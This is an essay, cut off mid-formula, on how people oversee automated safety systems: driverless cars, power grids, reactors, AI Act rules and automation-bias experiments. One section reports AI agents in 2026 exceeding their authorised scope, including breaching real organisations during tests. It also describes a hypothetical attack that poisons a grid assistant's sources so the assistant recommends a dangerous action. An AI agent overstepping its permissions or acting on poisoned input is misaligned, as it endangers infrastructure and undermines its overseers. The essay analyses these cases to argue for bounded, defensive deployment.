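About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using crash reports from all operators. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and a language model classified the crashes. Waymo's best answer is that crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

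A second dispute is over which human drivers to compare driverless cars with. A New York report from the campaign group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars instead of with all drivers. Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.15 for the taxis and ride-hailing cars. But the campaigners also claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was "significantly higher". Miller (2026), who quotes this claim, rejects it.

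The numbers do not support that claim. According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece hostile to the report, Waymo had 3 such crashes in 220 million miles and New York's hired cars had 16 in 1.75 billion. The report's intervals for the two crash rates overlap, at 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the hired cars. The New York rate is less than a twentieth of the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for human drivers. Professional drivers are unlikely to be that much safer than everyone else, so the two datasets probably count serious injuries differently.

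### Not enough miles to compare deaths

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) is headlined with the answer "We Don't Know". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, citing evidence on serious injuries. The injury evidence now favours The Argument's view, at least for Waymo in its present cities, but it is still unknown whether autonomous vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers.

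American roads have about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo has now driven that far, but its cars were in two fatal crashes within the first 220 million miles. City Journal notes that neither victim was riding in the Waymo.

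A fairer benchmark is the rate at which human drivers in Waymo's own cities are involved in fatal crashes, regardless of fault. The IIHS figures give 4,895 involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over 220 million miles. Waymo's count of two is lower, but its 95% interval, 0.2 to 7.2, includes five. If the present pattern continued, Waymo would need about 550 million miles to rule out chance, roughly twice what it has driven. Detecting a difference of only 20% would take billions of miles.

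Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths compared with human drivers. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 paper that anticipated this problem and argued for other measures of safety. Serious injuries are the obvious substitute, though a system could in principle prevent many of them and still cause a rare kind of fatal crash.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

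On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and braked, but then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its rule for clearing the road.

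Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision. Here this fallback caused further harm because the car's software did not detect that someone was trapped underneath. Bloomberg points out that a human driver would probably have stopped. No remote employee could have intervened in time.

California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. The crash alone could not show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous on average than human drivers, but regulators had to rely on the company for the facts and could no longer trust it.

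### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections, some blocking traffic, until the company suspended the service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm what it had detected. So many requests arrived at once that they formed a queue, and the cars waited. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with more confidence.

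This was a failure of the human fallback rather than of the driving. When a traffic light fails, human drivers each decide for themselves, so one person's hesitation holds up one road. Waymo's cars all depended on the same team, so a single event could stop many of them at once. Such a stoppage would be worse in an earthquake, when fire engines also need the road. Crash statistics would show little of this problem because they include collisions with stalled cars but not delays to ambulances.

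### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo's remote staff give the car information but do not drive it. If a stopped car's software cannot determine whether a road is closed, an employee can look through the car's cameras and say whether it is closed or suggest a route, while the software still steers and brakes. Staff can also send someone to move the vehicle.

Remote employees cannot prevent a crash that is about to happen. At 25 mph a car travels 11 metres every second, and an employee would need several seconds just to understand the video. Remote help therefore suits problems that can wait while the car stands still, provided it has stopped somewhere safe and there are enough staff to respond when many cars need help at once.

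Other companies may let remote staff drive the vehicle directly over a radio link. Teoh and colleagues complain that the federal crash reports do not distinguish this from giving advice. An outsider cannot tell from those reports alone whether a person or the software was driving a car filed under "remote".

### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

Much of the public debate about driverless cars concerns a different emergency, in which the car cannot avoid hitting somebody and its software determines whom. In 2017 a commission appointed by the German transport ministry addressed this case in its 20 ethical rules.

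The commission put human life above animals and property. It prohibited any choice between victims based on personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It also held that genuine dilemmas, such as choosing between one life and another, depend too much on the circumstances for anyone to standardise them or program an ethically unquestionable answer.

The rules prohibit offsetting one victim against another, but they also allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions are consistent if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger. They are harder to reconcile if a car with failed brakes must steer away from three people and into one who would otherwise have been safe.

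In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), an online survey that collected about 40 million choices, participants tended to spare the young over the old. The German rule against weighing lives by personal features exists partly to keep majority preferences like this one from determining how cars are programmed. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the rule.

The Tempe crash shows how little these dilemmas resemble the usual problem. The software could not determine whether Herzberg was a vehicle or a bicycle, let alone estimate her age. Programmers more often make moral choices through settings such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. The commission's more practical demands were that cars should almost never need to hand control back abruptly and should reach a safe state without human help in an emergency.

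### Who answers under Britain's 2024 Act

Uber's operator was held responsible for a system she had not designed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent this in vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, by making responsibility depend on who is supposed to be in control.

| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself with a person in the driving seat | The company that obtained the authorisation; the person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives |
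| The car has asked the person to take over, and the time allowed has run out | The person |
| The car has no responsible person on board | The authorised company for the driving, and a licensed operator for overseeing the journey |

The person in the driving seat still has duties such as insuring the car. When the car asks that person to take over, it must allow enough time to respond, and it must deal safely with someone who fails to respond. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give false or incomplete safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Cruise's account of the dragging shows why such an offence is useful.

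The immunity applies only to authorised vehicles. A safety driver in an experimental car is still legally the driver, so the Act would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act also requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a more demanding standard than the one in the American studies, which compare cars with average drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average does not by itself make a car safe. Nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so Britain will struggle to measure cars against the Act's standard.

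### When it is safer to remove the fallback

Nobody can yet compare the same cars with and without safety drivers, because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless trips. The Uber car was also an early prototype, so its one fatal crash is little evidence of how a modern car would perform with a supervisor. The case for removing the human therefore rests partly on design. Uber could leave out hard emergency braking because the safety driver was supposed to do it. A company with nobody in the driving seat can't rely on a driver to brake, so its software must handle the emergency or stop the car.

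A driver who is merely present can therefore make a car more dangerous, and removing that driver can be the safer choice. But this depends on evidence that the software performs well alone. Waymo has supplied much of this evidence, while most of its competitors have not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers only "on a limited scale". His researchers want every operator to report its mileage by month, location and type of supervision. Regulators should require those figures before they let a company remove the driver.

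## Power grids, reactors and other infrastructure

Electrical engineers long ago automated the fastest decisions on a power grid, leaving no human fallback. They use protective functions, which are automatic actions that bring a system to a safer state, such as disconnecting a damaged line or shutting down a reactor. People still make the slower decisions, including who loses power in a shortage.

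### How protective functions work

| Protective function | What it measures | What it does | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line relay | Voltage and current | Opens the circuit breakers on a faulty line | About a tenth of a second |
| Load shedding | The grid's frequency | Disconnects blocks of customers | Under a second once the frequency is too low |
| Reactor trip | Power, pressure, temperature and flow | Drops control rods into the core | Two to three seconds |

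When a power line touches a tree, current surges to the ground. A common type of relay detects this by dividing the voltage by the current, which gives the impedance in ohms. Suppose a line normally carries 1,000 amps at 230,000 volts, or 230 ohms. A fault might pull the voltage down to 100,000 and push the current up to 10,000, or 10 ohms. If engineers have set the relay to trip below 20 ohms, it signals the breakers to open. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and by then the breakers have cut the power to the line. If the fault lasted much longer, nearby generators could fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

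Load shedding deals with a shortage of generation. All the large generators on a grid turn in step, at 50 cycles a second (hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a power station fails, the others slow down because customers are drawing more energy than the stations produce. At first the frequency falls at this rate:

fall per second = *f* × *L* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *L* the power lost and *S* the capacity of the generators still running. *H* is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose an isolated European grid loses 3 gigawatts and has 30 gigawatts still running, with an *H* of 4 seconds. The frequency falls from 50 hertz at 0.625 hertz per second. Unless reserves respond sooner, it takes 1.6 seconds to reach 49 hertz, where automatic load shedding starts in continental Europe. If it fell much further,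 power stations would disconnect to protect their turbines, which would deepen the shortage. Relays in substations therefore cut off customers in steps until demand matches supply.

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A reactor trip cuts their current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. A power failure has the same effect, so the mechanism is fail-safe. But the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, and other automatic systems must keep water flowing over it.

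### Simple rules that engineers can test

Many reactors have four separate sets of sensors and shut down when any two of them signal danger. Suppose each set misses one danger in 100, and they fail independently. The reactor then fails to shut down only if at least three sets miss the danger, which happens about 4 times in a million. If each set also gives a false alarm in one case in 100, the reactor shuts down needlessly in about 6 cases in 10,000. Requiring two of the four sets to agree therefore makes both kinds of error rarer than relying on a single set.

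Engineers can verify a rule like this throughout the plant's operation by feeding in an artificial signal and checking that the system trips at the right value. The calculation fails if the sets share a flaw. Four copies of one machine-learning model would tend to miss the same danger, so voting between them would add little protection. Nobody could test such a model on every combination of readings.

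*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in infrastructure, cites a 2024 technical report by the standards body ISO that covers one way around this problem, which is to put non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The AI can then optimize for efficiency while a simple rule limits the damage it can do.

### Operators who turned down the cooling at Three Mile Island

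At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to release pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so it suggested that the valve had closed.

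Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. This was the correct response, but the operators cut the flow within minutes. They saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But steam forming in the cooling system was pushing water into the tank while the reactor itself was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted. Little radiation reached the public.

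A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also criticised their training and the control room, where more than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes. Operators at an Ohio plant had made much the same mistake in 1977 without serious consequences, but no effective warning had reached Three Mile Island.

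Operators should still be allowed to intervene in automatic safety systems. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey ordered a shutdown, but the breakers that should have released the control rods did not open. An operator shut down the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Together, the two cases suggest that a person or a machine should be able to start a protective action alone, but that stopping one should require more evidence. Emergency procedures in American plants now let operators reduce emergency cooling only when several readings, including how close the water is to boiling, are all satisfactory.

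Some newer reactors also give operators more time to respond. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operator action.

### An hour to decide in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had time to prevent a blackout but did not know that they needed to. The alarm software in their control room had failed at about 14:14. They received no warning of the failure, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally.

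According to BTW Media, FirstEnergy lost its first high-voltage line to a tree at 15:05:41 and two more to trees over the next 36 minutes. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had no corresponding alarms. Each lost line pushed more current onto the others. At 16:05:57 a backup relay disconnected another major line, although nothing had touched it. High current and low voltage had reduced the line's measured impedance to a level that matched a distant short circuit.

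After that, nobody could have contained the failure. Investigators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* found that the blackout spread from Akron across much of the north-east in seven minutes. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some areas had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

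Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, about a fortieth of the load eventually lost, could have averted the wider 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system there to shed load when voltage fell, so the cut depended on its operators. By rough proportion, they would have had to deliberately black out over a million people. Any operator in that position has a reason to wait, because if the cut works, the customers who lose power never see the larger blackout it prevented.

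NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American grid reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to the alarm software. The report is right about the trees, which FirstEnergy should have trimmed, but it is less fair to the operators on shift, who did not know they had a decision to make. The task force's main recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress did so in 2005.

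### Eighty seconds in Spain and Portugal

Operators did not have an hour to act in the blackout of 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The report is a briefing by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, on an investigation by 49 experts.

Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as the large coils called shunt reactors (unrelated to nuclear reactors), lowers the voltage. Spanish operators switched their shunt reactors by hand.

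In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. The times below come from the briefing and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report.

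| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise; large renewable plants begin to cut output by about 500 megawatts and so absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts start to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
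| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the grid collapses |

Operators had 79 seconds from the first rise in voltage until the peninsula fell out of step, and 22 seconds from the first large disconnection. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unconnected at 12:32, and operators could not connect it fast enough. The panel recommends automating this equipment. Human control was one of the causes in this case, because people were doing a job that a simple controller could have done in time.

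But automatic protection also spread the collapse. When a generator disconnected to protect its equipment, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next generator disconnected. Some owners had set their thresholds below the required limits, and some generators disconnected immediately, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spain's rules left almost no margin, because they let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts and required some generators to stay connected only up to that level.

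Load shedding also worked as designed, but it could not help. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that relays began to disconnect customers as the frequency fell to 48 hertz. Cutting demand helps correct a shortage of generation, but it does not lower voltage and tends to raise it by unloading the lines. According to the panel's simulations, heavier spinning machinery, the *H* in the formula, would not have kept Spain synchronized either.

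Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its own equipment had worked and that generators had failed to absorb the reactive power required of them. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The panel partly agreed, finding that several large conventional plants fell short of their targets, but the rules did not say how quickly such plants had to respond and did not penalise those that fell short. EPRI, an American research institute, adds that the number of large generators able to control voltage that day was the lowest in recent years. The panel names no single culprit. Its simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but not that automatic switching alone would have been enough.

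Better information might have been enough in Ohio, because the operators had an hour to use it. No display could have helped a Spanish operator choose and switch the right equipment in 22 seconds. People in Spain could still set the thresholds correctly beforehand and check that generators complied.

### Choices that a relay cannot settle

A frequency reading can show that demand must fall, but not whose supply should be cut first. In slower emergencies, governments and utilities leave such choices to named people who follow a published plan.

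| Choice | Who usually decides | By what rule |
|---|---|---|
| How much demand to cut | The grid operator | Emergency steps tied to reserves and frequency |
| Which districts lose power | The local utility | A rota fixed in advance, with exemptions for some critical sites |
| Whether to open or close a dam gate | The dam's engineers | A flood manual approved by a public authority |
| When to restart a reactor | The plant's managers | A review of why it tripped |
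| In what order to restore a grid | Grid operators, with power stations | A restoration plan |

In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power stations across Texas. The state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. This human decision prevented a far worse blackout, and by the operator's account the grid was less than five minutes from collapse. But the exemption lists drawn up before the storm omitted some of the sites that produce and move natural gas, so the cuts also deprived power stations of fuel. Utilities often could not rotate the outages, and some districts stayed dark for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

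Load-shedding relays raise the same question of fairness. Engineers choose in advance which district will lose power, by deciding where to install the relays.

Operators of a dam's gates face a similar trade-off, since holding water back may endanger the dam and releasing it may flood homes. The manual for Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland ranked the dam's safety first and the protection of towns second, but engineers still had to judge when to move from one aim to the next. After Brisbane flooded in 2011, a trial judge found the engineers negligent, and in 2021 an appeal court cleared the company that ran the dam. Software could have applied the ranking, but the two courts examined the manual for years and disagreed about what it had required.

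Restarting is slower than shutting down and leaves time for human judgement. After the 2025 blackout in Spain, several attempts to restart parts of the grid independently failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The transmission grid was fully restored at about four the next morning. An automatic reactor trip does not prove that the danger has passed. Since the Salem failure, American regulators have required plants to review every unplanned trip before restarting. The breakers at Salem had also failed three days earlier, but nobody realised because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

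### A scheme of four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen try to turn this kind of division into a general scheme for AI. They add a fourth mode, "human in command", to the three loop terms.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Design the limits and fallbacks | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping cascades |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predicting maintenance |
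| Human in the loop | Approve each action | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and points of escalation | Large outages, disasters, cyberwarfare |

Sharma and Pursiainen would choose among the modes according to the task's complexity, the risk, the consequences of an error, the response time, legal requirements and the mental load on operators. They would keep people in charge of crises because AI learns from past data and may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any in that data. They concede that stress and overload also degrade human judgement, so they want people to train with simulations.

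The scheme matches existing practice fairly well, in that relays work without a person and people approve the steps of a restoration. But the scheme draws on standards and earlier research, and the paper does not test whether operators do better under one mode than another. Its advice for each sector also concerns robots rather than control rooms. For example, it recommends a human on or in the loop for drones that inspect transmission towers.

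Switching from one mode to another is a harder problem. In the paper's account, systems would switch modes as conditions change, and people would take command in an unexpected crisis. In Spain, most of the 79 seconds would have passed before anyone recognised a crisis. In such a case, people can exercise command only through limits they set beforehand.

### What the law requires of AI in infrastructure

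The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. The preamble also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an ordinary relay or reactor trip falls outside the Act.

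Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

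The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not forbid fully automatic operation. The last item in the list, the ability to stop the system, is harder to satisfy on a grid than in an office. Halting an AI system that is holding down the voltage could start the cascade it was preventing, so a safe stop requires a conventional controller to take over.

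An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed companies' duties for these infrastructure systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties don't apply to most systems already in service before the relevant deadline unless someone significantly changes their design.

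Montana regulates this much more lightly. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers recognised standards. It doesn't reserve any decision for a person.

The most specific advice is voluntary. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies conclude that large language models, which can invent plausible falsehoods, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They accept simpler predictive models for tasks such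 as spotting a failing generator.

CISA and its partners tell operators to limit how much AI can directly control a process without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also want every such system to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage or temperature readings, which would have helped at Three Mile Island.

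This advice is compatible with the lesson from Spain, where waiting for a person was the problem, because fast control does not have to mean AI. A conventional controller can switch a shunt reactor when voltage crosses a threshold, and engineers can test it as they test a relay. Under the guidance, operators should consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI.

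### Operating permissions for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools and making their own choices. In 2026 such agents repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In August METR, an independent testing group, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

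These incidents happened on computer networks, mostly in testing, so they don't establish how often an agent would fail in a control room. They do show that an agent might cross a boundary that exists only as an instruction or as an assumption about the test. A utility therefore has to judge an agent by what its credentials would let it do, regardless of its instructions.

Requiring a person to approve each action adds almost no protection if that person has no separate evidence for judging the machine's recommendation. *SoK*, a review of AI security in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a dangerous switching action that looks like normal procedure. The operator on duty, short of time and tired of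 alarms, approves it.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which restricts an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm it can cause. Applied to a utility, and combined with the advice from CISA and its partners, this would mean roughly the following:

- The agent works on data sent out of the control network, so that it needs no permanent way in.
- It can propose a change to the grid, but a person or a conventional controller carries it out.
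- Where it may act directly, separate equipment enforces the permitted range, and staff can reverse the action.
- It cannot alter protection settings, alarms or its own permissions.

The last restriction matters most because the relays can contain a fault that an agent causes by adjusting a pump badly. If the agent can also change the relays' thresholds, it can remove that defence, and the error would surface only at the next fault. The wrong settings on Spain's generators likewise had no visible effect until the voltage rose. CISA and its partners also want an agent's actions logged under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of the staff.

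## How well people supervise machines

Most rules for human control assume that a person will notice when the machine is wrong and correct it. A utility relies on this when it makes an engineer approve an AI agent's proposal, and so do the state laws that require a doctor to sign a refusal of care. This works only if the person spots the error in time and, when the two disagree, is right often enough to do more good than harm. Stanislav Petrov managed this in 1983, while the Patriot crews of 2003 and Uber's operator in Tempe did not. A few accidents and near misses can't show how often supervision works. Experiments are better evidence because the researchers know every error the machine made.

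### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the basic problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade without use. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may make the process swing back and forth around its target, as a beginner would.

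The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, and the operators in Ohio did not notice in 2003. Making people keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

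Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator who must check the machine's decisions has an "impossible task". If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and may have no good basis for that either.

The paper bases its argument on earlier research and industrial experience and reports no new experiments. Researchers have since tested several of its claims.

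### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put drivers on a test track in a Volvo that seemed to steer and brake reliably by itself. The researchers told them to supervise it and warned that it might not react to everything, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long got reminders. The drivers followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. That car then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor warned them.

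Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but many did not understand that they had to act.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same drives in more detail. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not lead to earlier responses or prevent crashes. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, and 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to act. The drivers reported their trust after the event, so hindsight may have affected their answers. Some may also have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track.

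The result also held in a driving simulator. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared supervised automation with ordinary driving and found that drivers using automation began to brake or steer later and had less time left before a collision.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output or lack of a warning over other evidence, affects experts too. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a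 deliberately imperfect one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched in 20% of cases, those with moderate knowledge in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

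But switching can be reasonable. Participants identified only 53% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

The follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and education. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. Whether the adviser had finished its testing also influenced the cadets but made almost no difference to the public.

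This is encouraging, but training may not have caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers doing a short survey for course credit, and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released. Both groups also kept their own answer after correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure appears to include people whose first answer was already right.

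A person may approve something wrong by following procedure, without being biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures may require officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They think the early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect, and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, training the reviewers would not have changed much.

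### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

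In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

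Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while those who are bad at the task overrule the machine at the wrong moments.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there was some sign of improvement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. But it reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at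 each stage, so the exact values may change.

Both analyses are evidence that adding a person can make results worse, but neither shows that critical systems should drop their human supervisors. They measure average performance, whereas a supervisor at a missile warning centre is there to catch a single disastrous error that would hardly affect an average. Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of a task, as in the Swedish mammography trial, where software determined which scans needed a second radiologist.

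### One error in a thousand

Suppose a machine makes one error in every 1,000 cases, and a reviewer checks 500 cases a day for 220 days a year. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 58 seconds per case. Of the 110,000 cases the reviewer sees in a year, the machine gets about 110 wrong.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Caught in a year | Left in a year | Working days between catches |
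|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 77 | 33 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 33 | 77 | 6.7 |

On about 61% of days the reviewer has no error to find, and this rarity makes the errors harder to catch. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, as an airport screener looks for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, which is still ten times as often as the reviewer encounters an error.

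Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, which the table leaves out. Let *N* be the number of cases, *e* the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

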